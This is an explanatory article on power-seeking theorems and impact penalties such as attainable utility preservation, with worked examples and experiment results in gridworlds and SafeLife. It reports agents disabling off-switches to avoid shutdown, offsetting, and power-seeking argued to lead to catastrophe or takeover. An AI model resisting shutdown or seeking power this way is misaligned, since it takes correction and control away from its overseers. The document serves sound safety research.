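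Even when the conditions hold, more POWER does not always mean a better choice. Turner imagines someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Upgrading the teleporter would slightly increase their power, but it would waste a moment unless they want to visit that last place. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. POWER is based on the average of what an agent can attain across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

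The definition of "most" gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good goals, so they don't choose among rearrangements at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the broader argument from instrumental convergence to power-seeking AI.

### Agents that do not act optimally

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. This condition applies to any procedure that makes a decision based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if we can rearrange every setting that leads to death so that it leads to survival.

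Suppose a Pac-Man player can die to the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A player who maximises utility chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the player choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival. In general, if each such setting has n partners and no two settings share a partner, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead to survival as settings that lead to death. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that there were at least as many.

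This argument doesn't require the player to optimise. Suppose a player has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and dies only if the dial is at 1. This player is retargetable because we can turn the dial to any of the other five numbers. A player who chooses death at every setting is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room whatever the rewards for treasure, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable and will therefore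 have stronger tendencies to seek power.

The result depends on whether we retarget a procedure over actions or over final outcomes. At the start of the game, the player can press down, up, left, right or jump. A procedure that assigns rewards to these buttons will choose something other than "down" under most settings, because there are four alternatives. But if those four buttons all led to death, a procedure that assigns rewards to final outcomes would choose "down" under most settings, because most outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

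They did not see how to apply their main theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states, and they stress that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. Turner has since become more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post calling the original theory "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In his view, rewards shape how a system develops during training, and the trained system need not aim for reward. This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to using POWER as a measure, since POWER doesn't depend on what the agent will pursue.

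### Plans that the agent cannot find

The measure can overstate an agent's power because V* is the value of the best possible policy, even if the agent has no realistic way to discover it. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery.

They illustrate this with an environment in which the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the start, half of them lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The right state has more POWER because an optimal agent can choose among three final states there instead of two. But an agent that learns by trying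 actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can effectively reach only one final state from the right, compared with two from the left.

Suboptimal POWER replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Turner and colleagues represent the agent by a function, pol, that maps a reward function and a discount factor to the policy the agent would follow. They average the value of these policies over the distribution of goals, with the same normalisation as before. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

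The following table gives the results for uniform rewards and γ = 1.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Learning changes both the amount of POWER and which side has more of it. The agent in the second row should go left to keep its options open, while the fully informed agent should go right.

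This variant is closer to Goldman's idea of power. Goldman asked what would happen if Anna wanted something else, and pol likewise gives the policy the agent would follow if it had a different goal. Ordinary POWER instead measures what a perfectly informed agent could achieve in Anna's position.

However, suboptimal POWER is harder to calculate. Besides the environment and the distribution of goals, which ordinary POWER also requires, a designer needs to know how the agent would behave under every goal in that distribution, including goals it has never had. The result can also become outdated. If the agent in the second row discovers the two rare actions while it is on the right, its POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although nothing in its surroundings has changed.

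## How an impact penalty uses auxiliary goals

POWER scores a state by averaging over a distribution of goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to guide an agent while it works, so it must score every action. The designers choose a finite set of auxiliary goals, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the total change an action makes to its attainable utilities for those goals.

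### The formula

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as a sum over the auxiliary reward functions:

PENALTY(s,a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

Qᵢ(s,a) is the action value Q*(s,a) for auxiliary goal i. The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

Suppose the factory robot is next to the vase, and the designers use two auxiliary goals: reaching the charging dock and putting flowers in the vase. As before, the dock is 6 steps away, the flowers take 12 steps, each goal gives a reward of 1 on completion, and γ = 0.9. Waiting (the no-op) takes one step, so its action values are γ^7 = 0.478 for the dock and γ^13 = 0.254 for the flowers. The robot could also go around the vase or straight through it. Either move takes it one step further from the dock, and going around also brings it one step closer to finishing the flowers.

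| Action | Value for the dock | Value for the flowers | PENALTY | PENALTY ÷ SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.478 | 0.254 | 0 | 0 |
| Step around the vase | 0.430 | 0.282 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Step through the vase | 0.430 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.412 |

SCALE is the total that the agent could attain across the auxiliary set if it waited:

SCALE(s) = the sum over all i of Qᵢ(s,∅)

In this example it is 0.732, so going through the vase changes the robot's attainable utilities by 41% of that total. The agent's new reward function subtracts this fraction, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the primary reward R:

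R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × PENALTY(s,a) ÷ SCALE(s)

Neither step earns task reward yet, so the robot gets −0.104λ for going around the vase and −0.412λ for going through it. Whether this difference is enough to make it go around depends on λ and on how much the robot loses from the two extra steps, which delay the reward and add small penalties.

Those small penalties come from ordinary movement. A step away from every goal incurs a penalty of (1−γ)λ, which is 0.1λ when γ = 0.9 but only 0.004λ when γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues use. With a low γ, the penalty discourages the robot from walking anywhere.

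PENALTY adds up the sizes of the changes in attainable utility, so gains for some goals can't cancel losses for others. If an action raises one attainable utility by 0.2 and lowers another by 0.2, their average stays the same, but PENALTY is 0.4. AUP therefore penalises actions that exchange one ability for another, as well as any change in average attainable utility.

PENALTY is divided by SCALE because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 would multiply PENALTY by 100, and dividing by SCALE cancels this. But adding a constant to the rewards still changes the result. If we add 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step forever, the best policy for each goal and PENALTY stay the same, but SCALE rises by 20, so the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.412 to 0.015. Turner and colleagues allow designers to divide by the PENALTY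 of some mild action instead, which removes this problem.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" loosely interprets the penalty weight λ as the designers' view of how wrong the primary reward might be. The choice of λ also depends on how the task ends. In the paper's test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can't attain any auxiliary goal after that. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the agent gets a reward of 1 − λ for finishing, and if λ is above 1 it never finishes. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

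### Learning the auxiliary values

Someone has to supply all these action values. Turner and colleagues let the agent learn them while it learns its task, using Q-learning. This standard method keeps a table with one estimate for every state and action, and corrects an entry after each move. If action a leads from state s to state s′, the correction is:

new Qᵢ(s,a) = old Qᵢ(s,a) + α × [Rᵢ(s,a) + γ × (the largest Qᵢ in s′) − old Qᵢ(s,a)]

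The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves toward its corrected value. Suppose the robot's estimate for reaching the dock after a step is 0.400, and the step takes it to a place where its best estimate is 0.531. The corrected value is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to 0.439.

A single move updates the tables for all the auxiliary goals and the table for R_AUP. The robot can learn how far away the dock is without heading for it, as long as it tries enough different actions in enough places.

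Because the penalty depends on the estimates, the reward the agent is trying to maximise keeps changing while it learns. Turner and colleagues prove that R_AUP and its action values nevertheless converge with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited exploration, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and a SCALE that converges to a positive number.

### Reaching a state as a goal

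AUP grew out of an earlier measure with a different set of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x using N, the number of steps needed to get there:

reach(x,y) = the maximum over all π of E[γ^N]

Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise be:

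RR(s,b) = the average over all states y of max(reach(b,y) − reach(s,y), 0)

This is the AUP calculation with one auxiliary goal for each state, where each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its state once. Unlike AUP, it counts only losses, because taking the maximum with 0 discards gains.

Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. If it couldn't, the penalty was at its maximum, whether it had broken one vase or a hundred, so a robot that had already broken one vase had no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty when more vases are broken. With γ = 1, breaking the only vase in the factory makes 380 of the 760 states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. In a factory with two vases, breaking one would give 0.5 and breaking both would give 0.75.

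The same broken vase reduced the robot's POWER by only 0.0013. POWER uses goals that give every state its own reward, so a robot that can no longer reach half of its states can nearly always find another that is almost as good. If a goal rewards only one state, no other state can replace it. Two measures of what an agent can attain may therefore give very different results for the same event if they use different goals.

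Calculating relative reachability exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires a value for every pair of states, or 577,600 values for the factory. Thirty auxiliary goals, the default in *Conservative Agency*, require only 22,800 state values.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Counting only losses makes sense if the aim is to keep the unknown correct goal attainable, because designers have no reason to object if the agent gets better at achieving that goal.

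Turner and colleagues penalise gains because designers must also be able to make the correction. Suppose the robot is painting vases the wrong colour and the designers are about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will be shut down, and its attainable utility for almost every goal will fall to 0. If it disables the off-switch or hides in the factory, its attainable utilities will be much higher than if it had done nothing. A penalty on absolute change counts this difference as a large impact, but a penalty on losses alone does not count it, so the robot has an incentive to hide and keep painting.

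The absolute value also discourages the robot from switching itself off. If it would stay on by doing nothing, shutting itself down would be a large loss. So the robot has a reason to accept a shutdown that is already coming but not to cause one. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues fit this reasoning. Agents that compared their situation with what it would have been had they never acted disabled an off-switch when the penalty counted only losses, but left the switch alone when the penalty also counted gains.

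However, many gains are what people want. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work from DeepMind, warns that penalising all differences can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change. For example, the faster wheels from the first section raise the robot's attainable utilities for the dock and the flowers by a total of 0.447, while breaking the vase lowers them by 0.282. AUP therefore penalises fitting the wheels more heavily than breaking the vase.

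### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's broader reason for penalising gains concerns AI systems much more capable than a factory robot. In a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, he wrote that preventing ordinary side effects from a superhuman agent was "a lost cause" unless designers could also stop catastrophic power-seeking.

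In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for having power. They have identical reward functions, but they compete because Ogre can't use the resources that Giant controls. Most other goals also benefit from resources, so an agent that pursues almost any goal at odds with ours may have a reason to take resources from us, even if it has nothing against us.

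The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is an event that destroys our ability to get what we want. If the conjecture is true, designers could prevent catastrophes by removing an agent's incentive to gain power, and may not need to teach it everything that people value.

TurnTrout presents this as an informal claim and derives it from two others, one of which is that humanity can still do reasonably well as long as it keeps control over the future. He supports that claim by arguing that much of what people value adds up over space and time, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop us from making things better elsewhere. Martín Soto objects in a comment that some past suffering may be so bad that later improvements could hardly outweigh it.

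The other claim is that an agent would realistically take control from us only to gain power for its own goal. TurnTrout is "fairly sure" of this, but he makes an exception for "evil" goals that value harming people for its own sake. He also limits the argument to a single capable AI, so it doesn't cover risks that arise when many people deploy similar systems.

The wording of the conjecture also matters. Joe Collman points out in another comment that people teleported to the moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that something else might kill them even if they had oxygen. In the same way, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe without being the only one. To conclude that an agent with no incentive to gain power is safe, we need the stronger claim that, except for evil goals, an optimal policy is catastrophic only because of power-seeking. TurnTrout intends this reading,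 but the theorems about POWER don't establish it, because they don't cover how one agent's power affects anyone else.

The conjecture is about an agent's real power, but AUP measures changes in attainable utility for the goals someone chose as auxiliary. An agent might gain a lot of power to achieve its own goal while its attainable utility for the auxiliary goals hardly changes. This is one reason Turner later considered using the primary reward instead of the auxiliary set.

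The off-switch argument is much less speculative, because it requires only that being switched off prevents an agent from achieving most goals and that designers sometimes need to switch it off.

### Choosing what to compare with

A penalty for change needs a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist other people's changes. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi.

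The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, avoids this problem. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every step at which it remains whole departs from the baseline. If the penalty for each of these steps is 0.1, leaving the vase alone for 15 steps after the rescue brings a total penalty of 1.5, more than the reward. The agent does best if it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

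AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It therefore penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs no further penalty and gains nothing by putting it back.

According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline assumes a reason why the world is suited to the correct goal. The starting-state baseline fits a room that people arranged in advance. The inaction baseline fits a world that other processes are arranging while the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep responding to the agent's actions.

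"Doing nothing" has more than one meaning. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes an agent that is present but idle from one that nobody deployed, since an agent's presence can affect its surroundings. For example, people may walk around a motionless robot or wait for it to finish a job.

### Effects that take time

Comparing an action with a single step of waiting can badly underestimate its effects. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1−γ) = 250. Waiting is worth γ/(1−γ) = 249, because an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch on the next step.

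The penalty is therefore 1. If the formula compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, which is worth 0, the penalty would be 250. After division by SCALE, the penalty of 1 becomes 1/249, or about 0.004, which is tiny compared with a task reward of 1. (The calculation gives the agent no reward for the step it spends waiting. If we counted that step too, since the agent is still on, both actions would be worth 250 and there would be no penalty at all.)

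The problem is that Qᵢ(s,∅) assumes the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal perfectly, and nearly every auxiliary goal would lead the agent to disable the switch at the next opportunity. In tests, the version of AUP that used this comparison disabled the switch.

The fix is to measure after a longer period of inaction. Using a model of the environment, the designers predict two sequences, called inaction rollouts. In the first, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for, say, eight steps. In the second, it does nothing for all nine steps. The agent is still on at the end of the first rollout, with an attainable utility of 250, and off at the end of the second, with an attainable utility of 0, so the penalty now includes the full effect of disabling the switch.

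A rollout of nine steps ends too early to include a shutdown due in fifty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the rollouts at every later step k, giving each comparison a weight of (1−γ)γ^k, so that distant effects still count, but less than early ones. If a vase on the belt breaks after 2 steps, the comparisons from then on have a combined weight of γ², or 0.81 when γ = 0.9, whereas if it breaks after 20 steps, their combined weight is 0.12.

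Even complete rollouts leave a problem, which Vika illustrates with a self-driving car. The car accelerates towards its destination on a straight road and will keep moving unless it brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout correctly predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for accelerating, whether or not it brakes later. When it reaches the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian has become the baseline and braking would count as an impact.

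Braking is a form of offsetting, since it undoes an earlier action, but here we want it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo earlier actions, even when undoing them would be good. Similarly, a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop has no reason to close it, because the baseline is now doing nothing with the door already open.

Vika suggests returning to the original inaction baseline and changing the task reward instead. In the conveyor belt example, the designers could give a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is whole. The agent would then lose more reward by letting the vase break than it avoided in penalties. This seems reasonable, because designers only have to describe the task correctly, not every side effect. But it makes the penalty depend on a well-written primary reward, and AUP exists because designers often get that reward wrong.

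### What the method takes for granted

AUP needs a no-op that is safe and easy to identify. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee over the seats counts as having no impact. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving, so other tasks would each need their own. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline.

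The method also needs the optimal values for every auxiliary goal. In a small grid, an agent can learn them by trying everything many times, but elsewhere it has to rely on estimates. If it underestimates what it could do with a new resource, it will also underestimate the penalty for acquiring that resource. The values measure only what the agent itself could attain, so they may not reflect power that it hands to another machine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores.

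Finally, the formula controls behaviour only if the agent maximises R_AUP. Most of the agents in *Conservative Agency* do, because they use a model of the environment to plan ahead and choose the plan with the highest modified reward. Systems that learn by reinforcement may not, because a trained system need not aim for reward. Turner later raised this objection to his own theory of POWER, and he added a note to his writing on AUP that calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. If he is right, subtracting a penalty would change what the system learns, and it might well learn to be cautious, but it need not aim to maximise R_AUP or consider its own power before it acts. The catastrophic convergence conjecture has the same problem, because it describes the optimal policy for a reward function, which a trained system may not follow.

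## What the experiments with random goals found

AUP relies on the guess that an action that damages the goal people care about will usually also change the agent's ability to achieve some arbitrary goals. Turner and his co-authors tested this first in five tiny grid levels and then, in 2020, in a much larger game. Both studies date from when researchers mostly trained small agents from scratch on a single game, so we shouldn't treat them as a guide to how current systems would behave.

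### Five levels with one trap each

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used levels in which the agent has at most 20 steps and can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. In each level, the agent can make one mistake that its reward function does not penalize.

| Level | The mistake | What it would be in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Wedging an object where nobody can get it out |
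| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | Injuring a worker |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch that would end the episode within two steps | Resisting correction while painting vases the wrong colour |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back | Building a car and immediately taking it apart |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Getting in the way of other people's work |

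Options, Damage and Correction test whether the penalty prevents harm. Offset and Interference test whether the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to behave strangely, so an agent without a penalty passes both.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing its task. Turner and colleagues subtract 2 from its score if it makes the mistake, but the agent never observes this deduction. It therefore scores 1 for completing the task without the mistake and −1 if it also makes the mistake. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the off-switch, so the best possible score is 0, which the agent can get by never moving.

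The default was 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates, people or vases. An agent called Model-free AUP learned its attainable utilities for these goals over 6,000 episodes. It moved at random for the first 4,000 and then mostly followed its best policy so far. Turner and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.996 and the penalty weight λ to 0.67, and averaged this agent's performance over 50 trials.

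Full AUP reused what Model-free AUP had learned, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and compared actions using inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time to see which mattered. Starting state AUP and Inaction AUP change the baseline, while Decrease AUP counts only losses. Relative reachability also counts only losses, uses the inaction baseline, and has one auxiliary goal for each state.

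| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard (no penalty) | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction AUP | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
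| Decrease AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The standard agent heads straight for the goal. On the way it pushes the crate into the corner, bumps into the person or disables the off-switch, depending on the level.

Most of the other agents also fail Correction. Relative reachability and Decrease AUP disable the switch because they don't penalize gains, and Model-free AUP disables it because it looks only one step ahead. Starting state AUP fails because its attainable utilities were already high at the start of the episode, when it could still disable the switch, so disabling the switch hardly changes them.

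Rough arithmetic shows that the rollouts determine whether the agent disables the switch. With λ = 0.67, finishing the task is worth 1 − λ = 0.33. With rollouts, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.67, which exceeds that gain. With the one-step comparison, the penalty is only about 0.003, so the agent disables the switch and finishes the task. This also explains why Model-free AUP leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, since finishing the task then has negative value.

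In Offset, agents using Inaction AUP or relative reachability put the vase back on the belt because of the inaction baseline. But relative reachability passes this level if it doesn't discount later states. In Interference, the Starting state AUP agent blocks the pallet to keep the level as it was at the start.

All these failures come from the baseline, the one-step comparison or the decision to ignore gains, not from the choice of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. So the table is good evidence for those design choices, but it doesn't show that random goals work better than one goal for each state.

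### Why five random goals were enough

More surprisingly, when Turner and colleagues varied the number of random goals for Model-free AUP, they found that five were enough. They argue that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They take the success of five as support for the hypothesis that these utilities are correlated.

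This seems right for these levels, but they are so small that a correlation is easy to get. Suppose a level has only 40 states, and pushing a single crate into the corner puts half of them out of reach. If we ignore travel time, a random goal loses attainable utility whenever its best state is in the lost half. The chance that five random goals all keep their best states is 1/32, or about 3%, so five goals are nearly always enough to detect the damage.

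Small levels also make the penalty larger. With 40 states, the best reward the agent can reach falls on average from 40/41 to 20/21, a loss of 2.4%, which becomes a penalty of about 0.016 after scaling by λ. If going around the crate takes two extra steps, the delay loses the agent about 0.003 and the extra moves add at most about 0.005 in penalties, so the agent goes around.

In the factory with 760 states, the goals are just as random and breaking the vase also removes half of the states. But the penalty is only about 0.0009, so the robot would break the vase.

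In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post about the experiments, Turner considered a related worry that AUP might work by roughly preserving the agent's access to states. If so, a level with a billion states would need a huge number of auxiliary goals to cover them. Correction has only about 19 states. Options has considerably more, and performance suffered most there when there were few goals, as we would expect if coverage matters.

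A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to calculate the attainable utilities of thousands of random goals and see how closely they rise and fall together. This would be easy in such small levels, but the study doesn't report such a test.

### A much larger game

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and whether it is alive at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive, so simple starting patterns can develop into chaos.

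SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In some tasks it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas, and in others for removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which the agent should leave alone even though they don't affect the reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley, who created the game, had tried simple impact penalties in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), but these almost always reduced performance. In one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

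Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had not interfered. A score of 0 means no disturbance, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could never learn the value of a goal that gives each state its own random reward. Turner and colleagues instead used an autoencoder to generate the reward. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the game. The autoencoder learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal.

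A second network then spent a million steps learning the agent's attainable utility for this goal. Finally, the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual increase gave the agent time to learn the task before the penalty for side effects became large.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four other agents:

- PPO, a standard learning algorithm, had no penalty. AUP used the same algorithm with the penalty added.
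- DQN, the older algorithm from the Montezuma's Revenge example, also had no penalty.
- AUP_proj replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of a reduced image of the game.
- Naive penalised every cell that differed from its starting state.

For most agents, the results come from 18 runs over four sets of eight levels. The researchers tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on.

| Task | What the agent does | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
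|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Builds grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| append-spawn | Builds grey patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| append-still | Builds grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| prune-still-easy | Removes red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lost reward in only one. This was an advance on the simple penalties, since Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance.

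The size of the improvement is less certain. Turner and colleagues show the spread only as shaded bands of one standard deviation around the learning curves, not in numbers. The NeurIPS conference published the study along with reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer noted large overlaps in several of the main results, and another considered the study a proof of concept and not a thorough evaluation. AUP's performance also seemed to depend on which set of levels the researchers had generated.

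The uncertainty is visible in the study's own results on append-still-easy, where AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects in the main comparison but 52% in a second experiment with the same settings.

The two best results in the table may also overstate how well the method works, because Turner and colleagues adjusted their settings only on append-still-easy, and agents learning append-spawn spent their first two million steps on append-still-easy levels.

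AUP's advantage was smaller when the levels did not repeat. With the same eight levels throughout, the default version cut side effects by 48% compared with PPO. With a new level in every episode, a version whose autoencoder compressed images into 16 numbers cut them by 22% while earning the same reward. The version that used a single number cut side effects by a similar amount but earned about a fifth less reward.

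### Which function, and how many

Turner thought the success of a single auxiliary goal was strong evidence against the idea that AUP merely preserves access to states, because one goal can't cover billions of them. He and his colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for most goals, so measuring almost any one of them will detect the damage.

AUP_proj did not consistently match AUP, which counts against the idea that almost any goal would do. On append-still-easy it had about as many side effects as DQN, which had no penalty, and on prune-still-easy it had as many as PPO. On append-still it did slightly worse than AUP. The paper's accounts of append-spawn conflict. One sentence groups AUP_proj with the agents that did "extremely poorly", but the same paragraph reports that it matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. The later discussion agrees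 with the more favourable account.

The choice of function therefore seems to matter, but the agents' penalty weights also differed, which confounds the comparison. The weight stayed at 0.001 for AUP_proj and rose to 0.1 for AUP. We can't tell from these weights which agent faced the stronger penalty, because the two auxiliary rewards have different units and this study did not divide the penalty by SCALE.

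It is also unclear what the successful function rewarded. When an autoencoder compresses each image to a single number, that number will probably reflect whatever varies most between images. In SafeLife this might be something like the number of living cells. If so, the penalty would discourage the agent from disturbing patterns fairly directly, and its success would be little evidence about goals in general. Although Turner and colleagues did not choose the function for its content, they did not establish what it represented.

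Adding more auxiliary goals made the results worse. The next table comes from the second experiment on append-still-easy, and all its rows use the same eight-level setting.

| Agent | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| AUP, 1 auxiliary goal, final λ = 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| AUP, 2 auxiliary goals | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| AUP, 4 auxiliary goals | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| AUP, 8 auxiliary goals | 1.27 | 0.2 |
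| AUP, 1 auxiliary goal, final λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| AUP, 1 auxiliary goal, final λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| AUP, 1 auxiliary goal, final λ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With four goals, the agent lost more than two thirds of its reward and still caused more side effects than with one goal. With eight, it caused few side effects but achieved almost nothing. The formula averages over the goals, so adding goals doesn't by itself increase the penalty. If each goal were another sample of the same underlying quantity, extra goals should have made the measurement more reliable, as they did in the small levels.

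Turner and colleagues were surprised by this result and couldn't explain it. The networks may have learned the attainable utilities badly. They found that goals based on larger compressed images were harder to learn, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of richer goals from that of poor estimates. The same problem could affect the results for different numbers of goals. The experiment therefore neither refutes the correlation hypothesis nor clearly supports it.

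The rows for larger λ show that the useful range was narrow. At 0.5 the agent lost more than half its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* later described this as a general difficulty. In chaotic environments, even ordinary movements have large consequences, so a strong penalty prevents the agent from acting, while a weak one can allow harmful effects.

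Naive's results help show how hard the tasks were. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on append-still and prune-still-easy, but also earned less reward. Nothing moves by itself in those levels, so penalising every changed cell comes close to penalising the side-effect score directly. AUP was most useful on append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does. Naive wandered around in that task and usually earned no reward.

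AUP's good results may have another explanation. AUP learned append-still-easy faster than PPO once its penalty began, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that helps an agent learn its task. An agent that learns a more careful route early might cause fewer side effects whether or not the penalty tracks its abilities. TurnTrout's later objection to treating reward functions as goals also applies here, since the penalty may have changed the agent's habits without making it try to preserve anything.

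### Side effects and power

Neither study compares the penalty with an independent measure of power. The small levels check for five particular mistakes, and SafeLife counts disturbed green cells. An agent that does well on both tests could still gain a lot of power in other environments, in ways that these levels don't allow.

Turner notes in a blog post that when the auxiliary goals are random, the expected penalty is at least as large as the change in the agent's power. Gains and losses can't cancel out in the penalty, so a low penalty rules out a large change in the average utility the agent can attain for these goals.

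However, a high penalty doesn't imply a large change in power. The guarantee also requires accurate values and enough goals to represent the whole distribution. The SafeLife experiments used only one goal and estimated its value with a neural network, so the guarantee provides little assurance there.

Researchers could have tested the connection directly by calculating POWER for every state in the small levels and checking whether the actions with the highest penalties changed it most. They could also have built a level in which the agent can acquire something useful for many tasks, such as a tool or a key. Correction is the only level that tests a large gain in ability, and the gain there consists of avoiding shutdown.

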